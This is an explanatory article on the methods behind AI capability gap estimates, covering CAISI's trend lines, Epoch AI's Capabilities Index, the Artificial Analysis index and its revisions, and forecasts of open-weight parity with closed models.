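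In July CAISI also explained how it draws the trend lines in its charts. It counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it has a higher rating than every earlier model from that country, and fits a straight line to those models by least squares. It starts with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model trained to reason at length before answering. Starting there is reasonable if progress changed pace with reasoning models, but it means each line is fitted to fewer models. An earlier start could change the slopes and therefore the distance between the lines in months. The shaded bands around the lines show the range of straight lines that fit the ratings, but not how the lines might change with other tests or weights.

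In May, CAISI promised to publish a fuller description of its method "in the near future". The July appendix covers the trend lines and the one-parameter model, but not how CAISI weighted the domains once abstract reasoning was no longer included. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), last updated on August 12, still refers readers to "prior published reports" for the method. Outsiders can recompute averages from the published tables, but they can't recompute the ratings or the lag in months without the weights and the results for individual tasks.

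## Epoch AI's index: estimating one underlying capability from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers far more models than the 35 that CAISI rated, because it relies largely on existing scores from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It treats each benchmark as a single exam question and estimates one number per model from all the scores. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from the "Rosetta Stone" paper, which Ho and colleagues wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind's safety team. Google DeepMind funded the work, but Epoch AI owns the index.

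### From a benchmark score to an index value

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α, which CAISI's simpler version does not have, sets how quickly scores rise as models get better.

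Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

These values make it possible to turn an ECI back into an expected score. GPT-5.5 had an ECI of 158.2 in May 2026. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × (158.2 − 145.4) is 2.69, and σ(2.69) is 94%. The table adds the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. (The slopes come from a later fit than the ECI values, so the percentages are approximate.)

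| Model | ECI, May 2026 | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 74% | 94% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 62% | 79% |

The gap of 6.6 ECI points corresponds to a difference of 12 percentage points on one test and 15 on the other. For two weaker models, one 3.3 ECI points above a difficulty of 145.4 and the other 3.3 below it, the same gap would correspond to a difference of 13 percentage points on WeirdML and 33 on ARC-AGI.

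The formula can also estimate a model's ECI from its benchmark score. A model that scores 39% on WeirdML has an ECI of about 140, and another that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has about 150, even if they have no test in common. Comparing them requires knowing how hard the two benchmarks are relative to each other, which comes from models tested on both, as Chen was in the example of the two exams. Chains of such overlaps connect common-sense tests from 2019 to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although hardly any model would get an informative score on both.

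ECI's zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Arena's ratings, so a percentage gap in ECI would mean nothing. The unit size is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the gap between those two models.

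### How the fit works

Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores were closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The current version is Bayesian. It starts from very broad assumptions about each quantity and draws thousands of combinations that are plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power, so the upward trend in the index is not built in.

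Real scores scatter around the expected score μ, and Epoch AI assumes that their standard deviation is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark (and not the curve σ). If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The noise model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so the program changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after normalization.

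### Three gap figures with three rules

Epoch AI has published three general gap figures based on the ECI.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap in points | When the trailing side counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (0 to 14) | The difference is not statistically significant |
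| Open-weight and closed models | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months | 8 (7 to 11) | It scores higher in at least 5% of simulated refits |
| Chinese and US models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (between 4 and 14 over the period) | Not given | It is less than 1 point behind |

The headline rounds the first figure to three months. Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger, but four months is well within the earlier interval. Epoch AI also switched from averaging over capability levels in 2025 to averaging over days in 2026.

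The gaps also varied widely around their averages. According to Epoch AI, the gap between open and closed models disappeared for a while in 2024, because Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini. China's maximum gap of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, so "4 to 14 months" is the range of the gap over time, not a margin of error.

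The lag is seven months for China but four months for open models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Under the stricter rule that an open model must have the higher estimate, the 2026 lag for open models is six months.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

In the May 2026 data, GPT-5.5's interval runs from 155.4 to 165.8 and Kimi K2.6's from 148.4 to 159.3. The errors in the two estimates are not independent, so the overlap between these intervals is not a good reason to suspect that the models are equally capable.

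These intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that draws a random sample from the benchmark scores, with some scores appearing more than once and others not at all, refits the index, and repeats this many times. A sample that makes hard benchmarks look harder raises all the strong models together. For example, one refit might put GPT-5.5 at 165 and the other model at 158, while another puts them at 157 and 150. Their ranges overlap, but GPT-5.5 leads by 7 points both times.

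The published numbers suggest that much of the error is shared in this way. The upper limits are 7.6 points above the estimate for GPT-5.5 and 7.7 for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5's upper limit is also 7.6 points above its estimate, although GPT-5 is one of the two models that define the scale. The average gap between open and closed models, by contrast, has an interval only 4 points wide, compared with more than 10 for either model alone. (The current method gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 no uncertainty, and each other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.)

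To judge whether a lead is real, you have to compare the two models within each refit and count how often each is ahead. Epoch AI does this for its lag, using the 5% threshold in the table above. With this method, noisier data shorten the lag, because a weaker model comes out ahead by chance more often and so counts as having caught up sooner.

### What takes the place of weights

Nobody sets weights by hand in the ECI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the benchmarks with the most signal count for more, and the formulas show roughly how much more. One extra ECI point raises the expected score by αμ(1 − μ). Squaring this and dividing by the variance of the noise gives the information that a benchmark provides about a model's capability:

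α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²)

A benchmark therefore counts most when its slope is steep, its noise is low and the model scores near 50%. Assuming equal noise, ARC-AGI has about seven times as much influence as WeirdML on the estimate for a model with an ECI of 145. At 158 it has about twice as much, and at 165 it has less than WeirdML, because models at that level get nearly everything on ARC-AGI right. This is an advantage over fixed weights, since saturated tests lose their influence without anyone removing them. But the mix of skills behind the index also changes with a model's level, depending on which tests are still hard.

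The choice of benchmarks still affects how much weight each kind of task gets in the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They also think their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Weighting by question instead of by benchmark would solve the splitting problem, but results for individual questions are often unavailable. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity.

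### Missing scores and best settings

Missing results can distort a gap. In October 2025, the highest-rated open-weight model was the May version of DeepSeek R1, at 139.6, more than 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open models had too few results to get an ECI. By December, Epoch AI had enough results to rate a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July, and gave it 145.3. Adding this existing model cut GPT-5's measured lead over the best open model of that summer by more than half.

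New results and refits also move models that already have an ECI. The comparison below uses the December 2025 and May 2026 data.

| Pair of models | Gap, December 2025 | Gap, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.4 | 7.9 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both close to the best models from their countries in December, and the gap between them hardly changed, which is reassuring for the headline figures. The gap between the second pair changed more. Gemini 3 Flash had only just come out in December, and a new model's ECI tends to be based on few benchmark results.

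Some of those results come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report every result. Open-weight models also do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed labs sometimes hold back their strongest models. Both of these problems would make the gap look too small.

Many models also have several settings, such as low, medium and high reasoning effort. In October 2025 each setting had its own ECI, and GPT-5 got 150.0 at medium effort but only 148.5 at high. The index now combines the settings and uses the best score on each benchmark. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but the highest of several scores includes some luck, as with the private variants on Arena. If four settings are equally good and chance moves scores by 3 percentage points (one standard deviation),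 the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. The May data list GPT-5.2 at four effort levels and most Chinese models at only one, so the rule probably widens the gap slightly.

### The case for one dimension

An index like this makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The second figure would be far lower if mathematics, coding and reasoning were unrelated skills.

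A single number per model also fits the scores well. Ho and colleagues compared the actual scores with those their formula predicts. On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. Because the formula was fitted to these same scores, the percentages measure how well one number summarizes the data, not how well it predicts new results.

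A better test is whether the index predicts something it was not built from. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Six of those benchmarks did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models.

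All this evidence is strongest for models that are far apart. Epoch AI notes that scores on a test covering models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with scores on almost any other test of those models, because models improved at everything in those years. A gap figure usually compares models released within a year of each other, and their ranking is more likely to differ from test to test.

### "Claudiness" and the four-axis version

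Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what a single dimension leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, as you would expect from general capability. (Harbor-Index, with newer and mostly agentic tests, attributes 67% to a single score.)

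The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, but its weights form a recognizable pattern.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
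| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Hardest mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Compared with other models at its general level, a model with a high value is better at working as an agent and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The name comes from the five models with the highest values, which were all Claude models. The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

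The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar results, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. It also covered only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores.

The post considers two possible reasons why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate, and models improve at all of them together only because developers train them in each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. In a deep world, a model that is seven months behind on the benchmarks is probably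 about seven months behind on untested tasks too. In a contingent world, it could be level or years behind on any task its developer had neglected.

In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four skills and added groups of humans as test-takers. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but score near chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The researchers used several skills because a single scale cannot represent both patterns. The four skills are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. AI models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge but still behind human experts on fluid intelligence.

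The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single-axis version did. Its log score, which measures how probable the left-out scores were under each version, was about 1,000 points higher (plus or minus 33). Part of that advantage may come from the humans, whose profile a single axis fits badly, so it is weaker evidence against using one axis to compare models with each other.

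Estimating four axes also takes more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. To get consistent axes, the researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Missing data is therefore part of the reason for using one dimension.

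### Are equal steps on the scale equal steps in ability?

The FAQ describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*. The index assumes one particular S-shaped curve for every benchmark, and that curve determines how large each step is. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would give different step sizes. According to Lewis, the scores alone show which model is ahead but not by how much. Likewise, nobody can check whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

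The size of a capability gap depends heavily on the choice of scale, as time horizons show. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update added more capability than the entire previous history of AI. On the ECI it added 5.4 points, about a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These results are largely consistent, because 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. But if each doubling adds about the same number of ECI points, it counts as the same amount of progress on the ECI, whereas on a scale proportional to the time horizon it counts as twice as much as the one before.

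Lewis concedes that the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, since the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The more serious objection is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The first reasoning models appeared shortly after that date, but Lewis points out that a wave of new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared around then. These tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Tests that suit reasoning models could make the improvement from those models look larger than it was.

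Time horizons also grew faster in 2024, but Lewis thinks they may share the same flaw. WeirdML on its own showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation, though Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The method for detecting a change of pace is also unreliable. In simulations by Ho and colleagues with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Lewis's argument about the scale undermines gaps in points much more than backward-looking lags in months. An average lead of 8 points means little if a point is worth different amounts at different levels. But a backward-looking lag depends only on how the models rank. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has a higher ECI than GPT-5 and a lower one than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on November 18, 2025. It was therefore about five months behind at release, and stretching or squeezing the scale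 would not change that. A different set of benchmarks could change the lag, because it might put Kimi K2.6 above Gemini 3 Pro or below GPT-5.

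## Kimi K3: one model, lags from about one month to eleven

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights later. In Moonshot's reported results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was 49 days old at the time, Sol was 7 and Fable 5 was 37, so anyone counting wins could have concluded that the gap had almost disappeared.

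Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol overall. Clark quotes this statement in *Import AI 465* and suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to popular benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) objects to the selection of tests. Of the 35 tests, 24 cover vision or agentic work, and none cover long documents, cybersecurity or biology. scaling01 thinks the results show that K3 matches leading US models at coding, but don't show that it matches them overall.

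The same post calculates K3's lag on two composite indices, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the ECI.

| How the lag is calculated | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the first US model with a higher score | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Back to the last US frontier model with a lower score | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Interpolation between those two models | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
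| Distance between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The post also forecasts a forward-looking lag of about 11 months, measured to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### From a score to a date

A trailing model's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 57, Opus 4.8 scored 56 and Fable 5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Counting back to Fable 5 gives a lag of 37 days, or 1.2 months, which is likely an underestimate because US developers probably passed 57 on the way to 60. Counting back to Opus 4.8 gives 49 days, or 1.6 months, which is likely an overestimate because Opus 4.8 scored slightly below K3.

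Interpolation assumes steady progress between the two releases, which were 12 days apart. K3's score is a quarter of the way from 56 to 60, so the frontier would have reached it three days after the earlier release. That date is 46 days, or 1.5 months, before K3's release.

The third method fits one smooth curve to the best US models over time and another to the best Chinese models, then measures the horizontal distance between the curves. According to scaling01, this is the best method because it reflects the longer trend and shows whether the gap is growing. It gives K3 a longer lag on both indices, probably because it averages K3 with weaker predecessors. The curves overstate the lag if K3 is a lasting improvement on the Chinese trend, but if K3 is an outlier, the nearest-model methods understate China's lag.

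The range from 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI is not a margin of error. It only shows where K3's estimated score of 155.5 falls between two US releases, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The score's 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released eight months before K3, has 154.0 in Epoch AI's data, and GPT-5.5, about three months older than K3, had 158.2 in May. If the other scores stayed fixed, K3's lag could be anything from about three months to eight. (The real range is probably narrower, because the errors in the estimates are partly shared.)

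The score is also scaling01's own calculation from early results, some of which came from Moonshot. Before those results arrived, scaling01 had used K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index to predict an ECI of 158.3. The measured value was 2.8 points lower, though within the prediction's 80% interval. One weak spot was FrontierMath, where K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

The two indices also differ on how much K3 narrowed the gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight models went from 16 points behind Fable 5 in mid-June to 3 points behind a month later. On the ECI, K2.6 and K3 were each about five months behind when they came out. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects gave an estimate in between, that K3 had cut the gap from the "debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five.

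### The same point gap as two different lags

When progress is steady, a backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the frontier's speed, and a forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the trailing group's speed. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI was 161, about 5.5 points above K3's. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3.

- At Anthropic's pace, 5.5 points take 5.5/25 × 12 = 2.6 months.
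- At OpenAI's pace, 5.5 points take 5.5/14.3 × 12 = 4.6 months.

K3 and its score are the same in these two lines. The choice of models for the trend matters as much as the choice of company. Without Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, Anthropic's pace falls to 18.1 points a year, and the same gap in points becomes a lag of 3.6 months.

The slopes also determine whether a lag grows or shrinks. If both sides follow straight lines, the backward-looking lag changes each month by

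1 − (trailing group's slope / frontier's slope)

months. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year. Behind a frontier moving at 18.1, its lag would grow by about a quarter of a month every month, and behind one moving at 14.3 it would hardly change. On the Artificial Analysis index the Chinese trend was the steeper one, and scaling01's curves cross in late 2027. On the ECI they never cross.

### Eleven months to Mythos Preview

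Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's score 11 months later, on March 7, 2027. Moonshot announced K3 more than three months after the launch, 7.7 months before the trend line reaches that score. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, and counting from then would give a lag of 12.4 months.

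The 90% band around the trend runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, but it doesn't include the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score of 161. Epoch AI had not rated the model, so scaling01 estimated the score by converting a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index, with an interval of 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, a score five points higher would add more than four months. Using Moonshot's trend line instead of the Chinese frontier's shortens the central forecast to 8.6 months.

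Later results suggest that the 11-month forecast was too long. In Raschka's calculation, which uses a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, scored higher than every closed model before Fable 5.1, including Fable 5. Fable 5 had an ECI of 160, one point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. If the ECI agreed with that index, a Chinese model would have come close to Mythos Preview's level about seven months after Mythos Preview launched.

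The unreleased Mythos Preview sets the target for the forward-looking lag but doesn't affect K3's backward-looking lag, because weaker US models had already passed K3's level. But if a US company had privately reached that level long before releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, the lag between the developers would be longer than the lag between their products. Raschka raises the same caveat about private models.

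The measured gap also depends on whether analysts count announced models that people can't use. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first but noted that it was unavailable. The best open-weight models were 16 points behind Fable 5 and 12 points behind Opus 4.8, the best closed model available. Analysts can date an open-weight model by its announcement or by the release of its weights. Raschka uses the release of the weights and puts K3 95 days behind, or about three months.

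### How Artificial Analysis sets its weights

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and sets their weights by hand. The current version of its index, 5.0.1, weights four categories equally.

| Category | June 2026 (version 4.1) | October 2026 (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, later "knowledge work" | 34% | 25% |
| Coding | 24% | 25% |
| Science | 24% | 25% |
| General | 18% | 25% |
| **Share of weight on private tests or answers** | **20%** | **60%** |

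scaling01 criticizes version 4.1 of the index for setting weights by hand, giving agentic work and short coding problems 58% of the total, and ignoring how difficult and informative each test is. scaling01 still concedes that the index ranks models well and matches users' experience, because it concentrates on economically useful tasks. The post recommends reading the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

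Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* stresses real-world applicability and calls the index a "helpful synthesis" with limitations. For its separate profession indices, the company uses a taxonomy of work activities to weight each ability by how often it comes up in real work (Artificial Analysis' *역량 지수 방법론*, a Korean version of the method). The legal index gives 35% to legal knowledge and 15% to reasoning, while the engineering index gives 30% to reasoning. The ECI's statistical weights aren't based on how often people use a skill, so a test can count heavily even if few people need the skill it measures.

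Hand-set weights are also visible, so outsiders can trace a gap to the benchmarks behind it. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. The published scores and weights show which benchmarks account for most of that 12-point gap.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
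| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

Science and difficult exam questions have 35% of the weight but account for about 70% of K3.1 Pro's gap. That deficit may matter less to someone who wants a model for office automation. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

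The index also depends on choices that are less obvious than the percentage weights. AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, produces an Elo-style rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result 15% of the weight. A 200-point lead, enough to win about 76% of comparisons, therefore adds only 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double that. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and guessing, are the company's own. They make up 30% of the index, and outsiders can see only samples of them.

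The gap also depends on how much computing a model may use. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 5.5 scores 58, which is 12 points above K3.1 Pro, and costs about $10 a task. At low effort, it costs a tenth as much but scores 35, which is 11 points below K3.1 Pro.

### How a ceiling compresses differences

The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, as do most of the tests it combines. Near 100, a large improvement in ability raises the score only slightly. The logit transformation undoes this compression if scores rise with ability along the usual S-shaped curve.

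| Increase in score | Points | Increase in logits |
|---|---|---|
| From 57 to 60 | 3 | 0.12 |
| From 87 to 90 | 3 | 0.30 |
| From 94 to 97 | 3 | 0.72 |

On the logit scale, the last increase is almost six times as large as the first. The logit transformation cut the average error by 37% when scaling01 predicted ECI values from Artificial Analysis scores. That improvement came from the whole range of models, including very weak ones. The transformation makes little difference for K3 and its rivals, because their index scores were between 55 and 60, where the curve is nearly straight.

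Compression within the individual tests matters more. Suppose an index averages two tests. A closed model scores 95 and an open model 93 on the older test, which is nearly saturated, and they score 60 and 40 on the newer one. The average gap is 11 points. If the index's builder replaces the older test with another on which the models score 60 and 40, the gap becomes 20, although neither model has changed.

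Dropping easy questions has the same effect. The index's version of CritPt v2 leaves out 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full test, a gap of 15 points.

### Revisions that moved the gap

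Artificial Analysis often replaces the tests in its index. In January 2026 it dropped three that top models had mostly mastered, and the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. In June it removed IFBench, which tests instruction following, because of saturation. In September it removed the science test GPQA Diamond for the same reason, after delaying updates to keep the index stable through several major launches (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it introduced version 5 of the index.

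The same pairs of models can be compared before and after some of these changes. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the later scores for K3 and Sol come from its *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Pair of models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60 and 54 (gap 6), version 4.0 | 55 and 43 (gap 12), version 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 and 52 (gap 8), version 4.0 | 55 and 44 (gap 11), version 4.1 |
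| GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 59 and 57 (gap 2), version 4.1 | 47 and 44 (gap 3), version 4.3 |

The June revision doubled GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6. It also moved K2.6 from two points ahead of V4 Pro, the other Chinese model, to one point behind. The September revisions hardly affected Kimi K3, partly because it is strong on some of the tests Artificial Analysis added. In July it came second on AA-Briefcase, just behind Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026)).

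The October revision had the largest effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The 12-point figure counts K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models with published weights scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Opus 5.5. Eight days later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and that gap fell to 12 points.

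A revision can stretch the distances between models while barely changing their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality, then removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The models' ranking stayed almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated rate at which prices were falling, originally 0.73 log points a year, changed by 0.49.

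A wider gap in points may not mean a longer lag in months, because a revision also changes the scores of older closed models. But calculating the lag requires those models' scores on the new version, and many do not exist. On November 2, only 15 of the 110 models in a gallery kept by Raschka (2026) had a total for version 5.

The blogger datamager (2026) noticed that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although models had improved. To fix this, datamager used item response theory to put all versions of the index on one scale without a ceiling, keeping each model's rating fixed when new tests arrived. On this scale, Kimi K3 scored 1,846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900. The frontier had been gaining either 302 or 519 points a year, depending on the period used, so the 54-point gap equals 2.1 months of progress at the slower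 rate or 1.2 months at the faster one.

The same method lets datamager estimate when each test will saturate. GPQA Diamond had already saturated, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, was projected to saturate after 2028. Artificial Analysis still dropped SciCode from its index in October 2026, so saturation is not its only reason for changing the tests.

In October, Artificial Analysis introduced its own solution, the Progress Index, which also uses item response theory. It is meant to compare models released years apart on a consistent scale. The company still uses its Intelligence Index to measure how useful current models are.

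### The forecast of parity on December 3, 2026

About six months before that date, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones on the Intelligence Index each month. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the monthly lags reached zero around December 3, 2026. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a similar trend on the same index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for V4 Pro. CAISI placed V4 Pro eight months behind.

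Dborin did not trust this result and repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown moderately.

The index lag can shrink while the average lag stays flat because an index gives more influence to tests whose scores rise quickly. For example, an index might weight two tests equally. On the first, the frontier gains 4 points a month and open models are level with it. On the second, the frontier gains 1 point a month and open models are 10 points, or 10 months, behind. The average of the two lags is 5 months. On the combined index, open models are 5 points behind a frontier that gains 2.5 points a month, so the lag is only 2 months. Fast progress in coding can likewise pull the index lag toward the short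 lag in coding.

Raschka calculated a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on that exact date. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both Dborin and Raschka measured backward-looking lags behind publicly available closed models, but they used different indices. Raschka chose the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. Of the nine tests in the June version, only AA-Omniscience remained in roughly the same form in December, so nobody could check the forecast using the version of the index that existed when Dborin wrote.

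The prediction of parity failed on both indices. K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader on the Progress Index, and in late October it had been 12 points behind on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Just before version 5, though, the gap on that index was 3 points, so the prediction would have looked nearly right.

Dborin's flat line of just under five months was also too high. It was closer than the projection of zero if the lag is taken as 93 days, but not if it is taken as 64 days, the lag at K3.1 Pro's release. The 93-day figure is the fairer comparison because Dborin measured the lag every month rather than only at releases.

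## Public and private benchmarks: how test selection changes the open-weight lag

The main result of *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis that Ihle (2026) announced in May, is that the measured lag of open-weight models is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The analysis draws about 110 measurements from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The best open models trailed closed models by 4 to 6 months on the public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

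### Timing each score level separately

Ihle's method measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models already have:

1. Set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five points from 5% upward.
2. Find the first closed model and the first open model to pass each threshold.
3. Count the months between the two models' release dates.
4. Leave out repeats and doubtful cases.
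5. Place each delay at the open model's release date, and draw a smoothed average through the points.

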